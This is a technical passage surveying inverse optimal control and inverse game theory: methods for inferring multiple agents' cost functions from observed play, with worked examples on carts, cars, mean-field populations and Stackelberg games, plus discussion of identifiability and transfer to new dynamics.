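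In feedback play, the same people first push by 2 each, which brings the cart to 9, and then by 3 each, which brings it to 3. They hold back at first because each expects the other to make up part of what is left. If one person pushes one unit more at the start, the other pushes a third of a unit less later, so the cart ends up only two thirds of a unit closer to the mark. An observer who treats the other person's pushes as fixed gets $r = 3/2$ from the first push and $r = 1$ from the second. Minimising the total squared violation gives 1.15, so the observer mistakes part of the strategic holding back for a dislike of effort.

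Because each open-loop fit concerns only one agent, single-agent techniques apply. The usual conditions run backward from the end of the record, so the number of unknowns grows with its length. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (Molloy, Ford and Perez, 2020) runs them forward. The only unknowns are then the weights and one starting value for each state variable, and a program can process each new state and action as it arrives without storing the record. It skips moments when an action is at its limit, such as a fully pressed accelerator, because the slope need not be zero there. The derivative of the next state with respect to the current one must be invertible.

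### Estimating the reactions first

Another way to handle feedback play is to estimate how the other agents react before inferring any costs. In the cart example, the observer can see that the second person corrects a third of the deviation at the last step. Building this rule into the dynamics turns the first person's problem into a single-agent one. The condition for the first push becomes $2r = \tfrac23\cdot3$, which gives the correct value, $r = 1$.

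*Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this substitution for feedback play and fits each player directly for open-loop play. In both cases, it applies the maximum-entropy model to one player's costs at a time, using Levine and Koltun's quadratic approximation.

The paper proves that its estimates are unbiased in the sense that trajectories drawn from the fitted model have the same average costs, under the players' true weights, as trajectories drawn from the model with the true weights. It doesn't prove that the estimated weights themselves are right on average, which is the usual meaning of "unbiased". The proof assumes that the average features in the record equal the expected features under *every* player's separate model. When the players want different things, this is unlikely to hold exactly, because each model describes the whole interaction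 from one player's point of view.

The simulations show the difference between matching behaviour and recovering weights. Two players tilt a beam to control a ball rolling along it. The table gives player 1's weights for the version with linear dynamics, where the observer fixes the weight on effort at its true value.

| Player 1's weight on | True | Open-loop fit | Feedback fit |
|---|---|---|---|
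| Ball position | 20 | 19.36 | 19.42 |
| Ball speed | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Beam angle | 1 | 1.38 | −0.38 |
| Angular speed | 1 | 0.90 | 1.02 |

In the feedback fit, the weight on the beam's angle has the wrong sign, but the largest error in the reproduced motion is only 1.3% of the peak value, and the largest error in the players' torques is 3.2%. When the noise is about a tenth as large as the signal, these errors rise to 30% and 38%.

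In linear-quadratic games, the players' feedback policies are linear and ordinary least squares can estimate them from the record, so Mehr and colleagues' objection that the method needs these policies in advance is overstated. The objection is more serious for nonlinear games, where the observer may not know what form the policies take. Their other objection, that the method neglects the coupling between players, matters when the players are noisy. The substitution captures the other player's average reaction, but the model still treats the next state as certain. If the other player makes a random error, the fit treats it as something player 1 could have foreseen, as with the gust of wind in the lane-keeping example.

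Recent methods for linear-quadratic games also estimate the policies first. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) recovers the players' strategies and then looks for costs that satisfy the coupled Riccati equations. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) lets the costs change from step to step and bounds the error caused by estimating the policies from a limited number of trajectories.

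*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) adds constraints that all the agents share, such as a minimum distance between cars. The method works backward through the record and solves a small quadratic program for each agent at each step, without searching for an equilibrium. A second calculation separates the effect of the constraint from the agent's preferences. A car may turn sharply because its driver wants to go that way or because another car is in the way, and only the first reason should affect the inferred cost. In simulations, the recovered costs reproduced the agents' policies and trajectories. In games without the shared constraints, Ren and Kamgarpour also applied recovered costs to systems with slightly different dynamics, including real robots. The performance loss grew in proportion to the errors in the dynamics and the costs.

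### Noisy and incomplete records

The methods that check slopes require every state and action, but a camera may record only noisy positions of the cars. An observer can smooth the record into a trajectory that the cars could have driven, and then fit the costs to it. Any error in the smoothed trajectory carries over into the fitted costs.

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, estimate the trajectory and the costs together. If $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of measurements, their program solves

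$$\max_{\theta,\,\mathbf{x},\,\mathbf{u},\,\boldsymbol{\lambda}} \; p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{u}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{G}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u},\boldsymbol{\lambda};\theta) = 0.$$

The constraint $\mathbf{G} = 0$ contains the dynamics and every agent's first-order conditions for an open-loop equilibrium. The multipliers $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ measure how a small change in the state would affect each agent's remaining cost. The program can move the estimated trajectory away from the measurements, but only to one that satisfies the constraint for some set of costs. One car's measured path can therefore help correct the estimate of another's.

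Computing equilibria inside the fit makes the optimisation problem harder. The weights now multiply unknown states, so the constraints are nonlinear even in a linear-quadratic game, and the problem isn't convex. The program starts from the smoothed record, which should help it find the equilibrium the agents played when there are several. It checks only slopes, so it accepts local equilibria and could in principle accept points like the one in the example of the two cars on the line.

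Peters and colleagues simulated two cars that had to reach their goals without colliding. They made 40 recordings of the same 25-second interaction at each of 22 noise levels and fitted the cost functions to each of the 880 recordings separately. Without noise, both the new method and the two-stage method recovered the true weights. As the noise grew, the two-stage method became much less accurate. In 104 cases, its cost functions were so badly conditioned that the solver couldn't find an equilibrium, and the number rose to 218 when the recordings left out the cars' speeds. The new method had no such failures. It also did better on a motorway with five cars.

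The demonstrations were open-loop equilibria with costs of the same form as those in the fit. The experiments therefore show that the method handles measurement noise well, but they do not test it on agents who make mistakes or react to each other.

In the 2023 version, Peters and colleagues also apply the method to ongoing interactions. The equilibrium conditions cover future steps as well as observed ones, so the same calculation estimates the costs and predicts what happens next. In one example, a car turns left early to avoid a car it will meet later. The new method can account for the turn with a modest penalty on closeness. In the two-stage method, the game ends with the last observation, before the cars meet, so accounting for the same turn takes a very large penalty. It then predicts that the cars will move apart quickly. With five observed steps, the new method predicted the next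 ten more accurately than the two-stage method did with fifteen. The two-stage method was faster, though, because its problem is convex.

Feedback play is harder to treat in this way, because each agent's conditions at one step include everyone's reactions at later steps. Li and colleagues therefore go back to solving the game inside the fit. For each guess at the weights and the starting state, their program solves a series of linear-quadratic games, as the solver for the entropic cost equilibrium does, and compares the predicted path with the measurements. It computes the gradient of the path with respect to the weights by differentiating through only the last of these games, ignoring the effect of the weights on the linearisation. This gradient isn't exact, but the average error still fell steadily in the experiments.

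Li and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a leading car has to guide a following car into a particular lane. The observer saw neither car's speed and missed nine of the 40 time steps. In tests at ten noise levels, with ten recordings at each, the method predicted the cars' paths more accurately than the open-loop method of Peters and colleagues, including from new starting positions. It also did better in a task with three cars. But the true behaviour was a feedback equilibrium, so the open-loop method's assumption was false.

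### Learning costs during the interaction

A self-driving car has to infer within seconds what the drivers around it want. *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) treats this as a tracking problem. The car keeps a Gaussian belief about the other drivers' cost parameters and updates it with an *unscented Kalman filter*, which represents the belief by a small set of possible parameter values.

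Suppose the car estimates that another driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second, with a variance of 4, and represents this belief by the guesses 28 and 32. It solves the game once for each guess and predicts that the driver's speed a moment later will be 26.0 or 26.4, respectively. A difference of 4 in the desired speed therefore changes the prediction by 0.4. The car then measures 26.3, which is 0.1 above the average prediction and is exactly what a desired speed of 31 would produce. If the measurement noise has a variance of 0.04, equal to the variance of the two predictions, the estimate moves halfway from 30 to 31. The new estimate is 30.5, with a variance of 2.

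The filter never needs derivatives of the game's solution, but it has to solve many games. With $q$ unknown parameters, it uses $2q + 1$ guesses. Le Cleac'h and colleagues estimated three parameters for each of the other drivers: desired speed, desired lane and aggressiveness. Three cars therefore require 13 guesses. They solved the games in parallel on a 16-core processor:

| Cars | Average time per update (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) |
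|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 87.3 | 94.0 |

The average update is fast enough for driving, but the standard deviations are large, so some updates took several times as long as the average. The time more than tripled with each additional car.

In 50 simulations of each of three motorway manoeuvres, the error in the desired speed fell by a factor of 100 within 12 seconds, and the error in the desired lane by a factor of 20. The error in aggressiveness only halved. Aggressiveness affects a car's behaviour only when other cars are close, so the filter can't estimate it on an empty road. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this is harmless because aggressiveness doesn't matter for prediction until the cars are close. That is reasonable for planning the next few seconds, but not for an observer who wants to know the driver's preferences. Predictions of the next three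 seconds were wrong by about 4 metres at first, but after about one second of observation they were nearly as accurate as predictions made with the true costs.

This speed depends on a short, well-chosen list of parameters and on exact measurements of the cars' states. The model also assumes that the other drivers know everyone's costs, so the robot doesn't have to estimate what they believe about them. The method still worked well in experiments where the simulated drivers had only noisy estimates of each other's costs. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* drops this assumption and also infers what each agent believes about the others' costs.

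Ren and Kamgarpour criticise Bayesian methods in general because their results depend on an initial guess about the costs. A single Gaussian also can't represent two separate possibilities, such as a driver who wants either the left lane or the right one. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest a mixture of Gaussians for such cases. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) objects that the filter doesn't solve the harder feedback game. Its method instead learns to set the cost weights from features of the surrounding scene.

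### Very large populations

Solving for every agent's policy is infeasible when there are thousands of agents. A *mean-field game* replaces the other agents with their distribution over states, such as the share of computers in a network that are infected with malware. At equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given this distribution, and the distribution results from everyone following that policy.

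Fitting a reward directly is still difficult because every change to the reward changes both the policy and the distribution. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) describes how to avoid this by fixing the distribution to the one observed in the demonstrations. The solution approaches the correct reward parameters as the number of demonstrations grows.

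For instance, suppose an unprotected computer has a 20% chance of infection at the observed infection rate, protection costs 1 unit, and 73% of owners buy it. If owners choose according to the maximum-entropy model and we ignore later periods, the odds of 73 to 27 mean that protection is worth about 1 unit more than it costs, so an infection must cost the owner about 10 units. The calculation doesn't require working out how the infection rate would change if owners cared more or less about infections.

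Keeping the others fixed is the obstacle shortcut again, but it is justified here because a single owner can't noticeably change the infection rate, and so has no incentive to act to provoke a reaction. The shortcut only works for inferring the reward, but predicting what happens if protection becomes cheaper requires solving for the new equilibrium.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) use the fixed distribution to turn the fit into a convex problem. They look for the maximum-causal-entropy policy, also requiring that it keep the observed distribution stable. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that gradient descent with a constant step size converges. They assume finitely many states and actions and treat the population's distribution and average features as known exactly.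 In two simulated examples, malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators'.

The consumer example uses a more flexible reward based on kernel functions, much like Levine and Koltun's Gaussian process. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) also uses a kernel-based reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) studies populations that cooperate to minimise a shared cost, and describes this case as unexplored. Alkır and colleagues cite a 2018 method for cooperative populations that reduces the problem to a single-agent one but requires all agents to have the same reward.

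## What the record of a game can and cannot determine

Even a perfect fit can leave the agents' costs undetermined, because different games can have the same equilibrium. Suppose two people push a cart towards a mark at 0. They get one push each, so $x' = x + u_1 + u_2$, and person $i$ minimises $q_i x'^2 + r_i u_i^2$. At equilibrium, neither can gain by changing their own push:

$$q_i x' + r_i u_i = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{q_i}{r_i} = -\frac{u_i}{x'}.$$

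If $q_1/r_1 = 1$ and $q_2/r_2 = 2$, the first person pushes by $-x/4$, the second by $-x/2$, and the cart stops at $x/4$. An observer who sees the pushes can calculate both ratios exactly, but not the individual weights. Multiplying one person's two weights by any positive number leaves the pushes unchanged, so each person's weights have a separate unknown scale. The second person's higher ratio may mean that they care more about the mark than the first person does, or that they mind effort less.

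The first person might also dislike watching the second person strain, which would add a term $c\,u_2^2$ to the first person's cost. The two people push at the same time, so the first person can't influence $u_2$, and any value of $c$ fits the record.

With two pushes each, $c$ does affect the play, but its effect looks like that of a larger weight on position. If both effort weights are 1 and the position weights at each step are 1 for the first person and 2 for the second, the second person's last push corrects half of the remaining deviation. The term $c\,u_2^2$ then equals $c\,x^2/4$, where $x$ is the position after the first push. With $c = 0.4$, the first person acts as if their weight on that position were 1.1 instead of 1, and their first push corrects $0.266$ of the initial deviation instead of $0.25$.

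An observer who knows that the weights don't change between steps can still find $c$, because the last push shows that the position weight is 1. If the weights can change, a weight of 1.1 on the middle position explains the play equally well. The same ambiguity arises when there is no deadline and both people follow fixed rules. Watching the first person work with a different partner would help in that case, because the extra term is $c$ times the square of the share that the partner corrects.

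### Linear equations for the weights

The calculation for the cart extends to any linear-quadratic game. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) starts from the agents' feedback rules, $u^i = -K^ix - \alpha^i$, and from the matrix $F = A - \sum_j B^jK^j$ that carries the state forward when everyone follows them. At the last step, agent $i$'s state weights $Q^i$ and effort weights $R^i$ must satisfy

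$$(B^i)^TQ^iF = R^iK^i.$$

For the cart, $F = 1/4$, $K^1 = 1/4$ and $K^2 = 1/2$, which gives $q_1 = r_1$ and $q_2 = 2r_2$ again. The observer knows everything in the equation except the weights, which enter linearly. A second linear equation covers the part of the cost that represents a target, $(l^i)^Tx$. Together they have the form $M\theta = 0$, where $\theta$ lists the unknowns plus a final entry of 1, so the costs that fit are the ones in the *null space* of the known matrix $M$. The program then moves back one step, treats the costs already chosen as known, and solves the same kind of problem again. This requires $F$ to be invertible at every step.

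The equations always have a null space, so more than one set of weights satisfies them. One of the paper's tests has three players, three state variables and one action per player. At each step, a player has six distinct state weights, three linear weights and one effort weight, but only four equations constrain these ten unknowns. The program picks a solution with positive weights. The weights it picks at one step also enter the equations for the step before, so arbitrary choices accumulate as the program works backward.

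In practice, an observer has to estimate the feedback rules by regression. The paper proves that small errors in the rules cause proportional errors in the weights, provided the same positivity limits remain active. Halving the error takes about four times as many recordings. In a simulation of three cars crossing an intersection, the average error in the reproduced states was 0.07 with the exact rules, 0.10 with rules estimated from 100 recordings, and 0.47 with rules estimated from 20. These figures measure how well the recovered costs reproduce the play, but they can't show whether those costs are the true ones, because every solution in the null space reproduces the same play.

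Constant weights help a great deal, because every moment of the record then adds equations for the same unknowns. For continuous-time games with a deadline, *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) proves that each player's weights, including those on the other players' effort, are unique up to scale if the combined equations have rank one less than the number of unknowns. The equations can reach that rank only if each player can change every state variable directly and independently, because the method checks the equilibrium conditions only in directions in which the player can directly change the state. A driver can't do this, since the pedals change the car's position only through its speed.

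In the paper's test, two players each have two actions that directly affect two state variables. With 20 trajectories and all 500 time steps, the reproduced average movements and actions differed from the originals by at most 0.01% of their peak values, and the variances by at most 2%. The paper concludes that the method recovers the cost parameters accurately, but it reports only these trajectory errors.

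### When physics looks like a preference

*Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (Kumar and Reddy, 2026) describes every quadratic cost that fits a record of play in a game with no fixed end. Once the players' feedback rules are known, the conditions on one player's costs don't involve the other players' costs, so the observer can solve for each player separately. Each player's set of valid costs is also convex, so the average of two valid costs is valid too.

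Kumar and Reddy's results cover *descriptor systems*, in which physical constraints determine some state variables at every instant. Their example is a human driver and an automated lane-keeping system that turn the same steering wheel. The steering angle is always proportional to the sum of their torques, so only the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading have dynamics of their own. This gives two equations for each player's eight unknown weights, rather than the three there would be if the steering angle also had its own dynamics.

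In the simulated record, both players steered against the heading error, the angle between the car and the lane. The human applied 2.0 newton-metres of torque per radian, and the automation applied 9.5. One set of recovered costs reproduces this behaviour but also has a second equilibrium, in which the human applies 7.2 newton-metres per radian against the error and the automation applies 2.5 in the direction that increases it. An observer who solved the game with these costs might predict the wrong behaviour, even for the same car and road.

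Kumar and Reddy then required each cost to be a weighted sum of squares, as the true costs were. This removed the second equilibrium, but the recovered weights were still wrong, even though the steering matched the record. The true weight on the automation's heading error was 2, and the recovered weight was $-1.36$, which rewards heading error instead of penalizing it.

Ignoring the physical constraint caused a worse failure. Kumar and Reddy fitted the same record with a model in which the steering angle changes gradually instead of following the torques immediately. With the fitted cost functions, the real system had four equilibria, and none of them matched the record. The fit had attributed part of the steering mechanism's effect to the players' preferences.

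### Goals and avoided collisions

Constraints that the agents obey by choice cause a similar confusion. In the games of Ren and Kamgarpour, a shared limit such as a minimum gap between cars has the same effect at equilibrium as an extra linear term in each agent's cost:

$$\bar{l}^i = l^i + c\,\lambda.$$

Here $l^i$ is the agent's own objective, $c$ is the constraint, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is a *dual variable*, the rate at which the agent's cost would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. When the constraint has slack, $\lambda$ is zero. The agents' behaviour determines only the sum $\bar{l}^i$.

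For example, suppose two cars drive side by side at positions $x_1$ and $x_2$ across the road, and must stay at least 2 apart. Each driver minimises the squared distance from a preferred position, $a_1$ or $a_2$. The observer sees the cars at 1 and $-1$. The equilibrium conditions give

$$a_1 = 1 - \lambda/2, \qquad a_2 = -1 + \lambda/2.$$

Every nonnegative $\lambda$ fits the record. If $\lambda = 0$, the drivers are exactly where they want to be. If $\lambda = 2$, both want to be in the middle and stay out of it only to keep clear of each other.

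Ren and Kamgarpour's algorithm first finds $\bar{l}^i$ from the null-space equations. It then looks for a nonnegative $\lambda$ for which the cars stay far enough apart and which is zero unless the constraint is tight. Subtracting $c\,\lambda$ from $\bar{l}^i$ should leave the agent's own target. In the two-car example, the constraint is tight and every candidate $\lambda$ meets these conditions, so they don't determine a unique $\lambda$.

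The algorithm still returns an answer because its published formula for the expected positions includes the starting state and $\lambda$ but leaves out the targets. The formula is correct if every agent's target is at the origin. For the two cars, it gives $\lambda = 2$ and puts both drivers' targets in the middle, even if they are actually at 1 and $-1$.

The simulations couldn't reveal this problem. In all 100 random games, three players tried to get close to the origin while staying at least 0.5 apart, so the targets were where the formula requires them to be. Ren and Kamgarpour leave for future work the question of when the data determine the dual variables.

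More information can distinguish the two explanations. Ren and Kamgarpour assume that all agents have the same $\lambda$, so an observer who knows that one driver wants to be in the middle can infer that $\lambda = 2$ and that the other driver wants the same. Moments when the cars are more than 2 apart also help, because the constraint then has no effect. If the drivers' targets don't change over time, the observer can infer them from the linear term at those moments.

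### Games with finitely many actions

When players choose from a short list of actions, the evidence is how often they choose each one, because an action can't be changed slightly to measure a slope. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium, where each chooses better actions exponentially more often, with a known precision $\eta$.

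Let $Q(a,b)$ be the first player's payoff, and let $\mu(a)$ and $\nu(b)$ be the two players' choice probabilities. For each action $a$ of the first player,

$$\sum_b \big[Q(a,b) - Q(1,b)\big]\,\nu(b) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)}.$$

The second player's choices give similar equations with the opposite sign. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, there are $m + n - 2$ equations in total. Liao and colleagues assume the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and prove that the weights are unique exactly when the equations have rank $d$.

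Having at least as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee that the record of a game determines its payoffs. In a simple model of a penalty kick, the kicker gains $s$ if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and loses $s$ otherwise. This gives two equations for the single unknown $s$. But both players choose each side half the time whatever the value of $s$, and with these probabilities $s$ drops out of both equations, so the record can't determine it.

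An asymmetry in the game lets the observer recover the stakes. Suppose a successful shot to the left is worth $2s$. With $s = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, the kicker shoots left 49% of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 61% of the time. The goalkeeper's equation is then $0.44 = 0.44\,s$, which gives $s = 1$.

When the rank condition holds, the error in the estimated payoffs is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observed rounds. When it fails, Liao and colleagues' algorithm returns a set of payoffs, which approaches the true set at the same rate. They measure the gap between the two sets by the *Hausdorff distance*, the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set.

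*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating the set of feasible payoffs can be impossible when players follow an exact Nash equilibrium, with no noise in their choices. The difficulty comes from actions that players rarely choose. If a commuter always takes the motorway, it must be at least as good as the back road. But if the commuter takes the back road one morning in 10,000, the two must be equally good, since a perfectly rational player never chooses a worse option. The sets of feasible payoffs in these two cases are far apart, but a record of 100 mornings would look the same in both 99% of the time.

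Barbara and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for every action a player uses at all. If that minimum is 1%, ruling out an unseen action with 95% confidence takes about 300 observations. Once the observer knows which actions the players use, the number of observations needed to estimate the set to within $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

The noisy model avoids the sudden jump between the two sets. With $\eta = 1$, a commuter who takes the back road one morning in 10,000 values the motorway about 9.2 units more. A slightly different frequency would change this figure only slightly. But the estimate depends entirely on the assumed link between frequency and payoff, which we can't test from the record of one pair of actions.

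### Rewards that are good enough to act on

An observer may not need the true reward if the inferred one leads to good decisions. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) adopt this weaker aim for *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader infers the follower's reward and then chooses the policy that would be best if the inference were correct. They measure error by how much worse the leader does than it would if it knew the follower's true reward.

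The follower is noisy and, when the leader chooses each action $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$, plays action $b$ with probability

$$\nu(b) \propto \exp\Big(\eta\sum_a \mu(a)\,r(a,b)\Big).$$

The follower's choices depend only on the reward averaged over the leader's policy. Bergerault and colleagues prove that watching one fixed pair of policies can leave the leader with a substantial loss, however long the record is.

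A small version of their main application, wildlife protection, shows how this happens. Suppose rangers patrol either the north or the south of a park, and a poacher chooses where to hunt. Hunting in the north is worth one unit more, and being caught costs the poacher $p$. If the rangers split their time equally, the risk is the same in both places, so $p$ cancels and the poacher goes north 73% of the time, whatever the value of $p$.

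Rangers who assume that $p = 0$ would conclude that patrols don't deter the poacher. They would always patrol the north, expecting to catch the poacher 73% of the time. If $p$ is really 4, the poacher will usually go south, and the rangers will succeed only 5% of the time. They would do best to patrol the north 56% of the time, which would raise their catch rate to 52%.

A brief experiment would have prevented the mistake. If the rangers patrol the north three quarters of the time, a poacher with $p = 0$ goes there 73% of the time and one with $p = 4$ goes there 27% of the time. Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm chooses such experiments automatically. It fits the follower's reward by maximum likelihood and selects leader policies to which the follower's response will be informative. After $K$ rounds with $d$ unknown reward weights, the leader's loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, up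 to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than order $\sqrt{d/K}$ in every game, so the algorithm's loss bound falls with $K$ about as fast as possible.

These guarantees are useful to someone who can take part in the game. An observer with only a recording can't change the rangers' policy, and depends on it having varied for other reasons.

### Play that is not an exact equilibrium

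All the results above on linear-quadratic games assume an exact Nash equilibrium. In such a game, every local equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because each agent's cost has only one minimum once the others' rules are fixed. The assumption matters when the linear-quadratic game approximates real driving. An observer can expand the costs around the recorded trajectory, as GS-CIOC does, and treat a local equilibrium of the original game as an exact equilibrium of the approximate one. But the theorems don't cover the approximation error, so they give no guarantee for play that is only locally optimal in the original game.

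Random scatter in the actions is a smaller problem than a consistent flaw, because noisy agents in a linear-quadratic game follow the same average rules as exact ones, and regression can recover those rules from enough data. In a game, a consistent flaw in one agent can also distort the estimate of another agent's costs. Suppose the first person in the one-push cart example is timid and pushes by $-0.2x$ instead of $-0.25x$. If the second person doesn't expect this and still pushes by $-0.5x$, the cart stops at $0.3x$, and the observer estimates the ratios as 0.67 and 1.67 instead of 1 and 2. If the second person anticipates the weaker push and adjusts, the observer estimates the second ratio correctly but still gets the first wrong, at 0.75.

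Barbara and colleagues also study approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than $\alpha$ by changing strategy. The feasible set can then be learned without a minimum probability for each action, although small values of $\alpha$ require many more observations. Approximate equilibrium differs from local optimality. In the earlier example of two drivers in a shared lane, each could reduce their penalty by about 0.39 by changing lanes. An observer would have to set $\alpha$ at least that high to include the true costs, and would then also accept many costs under which the drivers make other mistakes of the same size.

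The noisy models of Liao et al. and Bergerault et al. allow for occasional mistakes, but not for a driver who overlooks the same much better option every day.

### Using the costs on a different system

People often want to use recovered costs in a new situation, such as with a different car. For the cart, the two ratios are enough to do this. If the second person's pushes become half as effective, the observer can predict that the cart will stop at $0.4x$. In larger games, the recovered costs may agree with the true ones only under the original dynamics.

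Ren and Kamgarpour prove that recovered weights still work after a small change in the dynamics of a linear-quadratic game without shared constraints. Suppose the new dynamics differ from the old ones by at most $\epsilon$, and the recovered weights are within $\epsilon$ of some weights that reproduce the original play exactly. For small $\epsilon$, each agent's true cost under the resulting policies then differs from its cost under the true equilibrium by at most a constant times $\epsilon$. This holds even if the recovered weights are far from the true ones, because both sets produce nearly the same policies on the original system, and a small change in the dynamics changes each set of policies only slightly.

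The constant is far too large for the theorem to give a useful numerical guarantee. It grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps. For three agents and 20 steps, it contains a factor larger than $3^{400}$, which has 191 digits. The theorem describes how the error grows, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

In a simulation of three cars at an intersection, Ren and Kamgarpour added errors of size $\epsilon$ to both the recovered weights and the dynamics. Over 30 random trials at each error size, the median difference in total cost grew linearly up to $\epsilon = 0.075$ and faster beyond that. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cars no longer followed their original paths.

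Another experiment used three small wheeled robots that had to reach separate destinations. The researchers recovered costs from an equilibrium computed for the laboratory floor, measured how each new surface changed the effect of the wheels, and computed new policies from the recovered costs.

| Surface | Average difference in total cost | Change in dynamics, $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory floor | 0.77 | 0 |
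| Paper | 2.46 | 0.195 |
| Fabric | 6.13 | 0.618 |
| Wet floor | 42.25 | 2.81 |

The difference of 0.77 on the original floor can't come from a change in dynamics, so it reflects other errors, such as imperfect movement by the robots. If we subtract it, paper and fabric each add about 8.7 units of cost per unit of $\epsilon$, which fits the linear prediction well, though this comparison uses only two surfaces. On the wet floor, the wheels slipped and the robots didn't move. Policies based on the true costs would probably have failed there too, so that result is weak evidence about the recovered costs.

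The robots tolerated a much larger $\epsilon$ than the simulated cars did, partly because their weights had no added errors and partly because $\epsilon$ depends on the units and scale of the system. An observer therefore can't take a safe value of $\epsilon$ from one application and use it in another.

The theorem excludes shared constraints because the dual variables may not be unique. This matters for the two cars because, if the required gap shrinks from 2 to 1, drivers who both want to be in the middle will move to 0.5 and $-0.5$, while drivers who prefer 1 and $-1$ will stay where they are.
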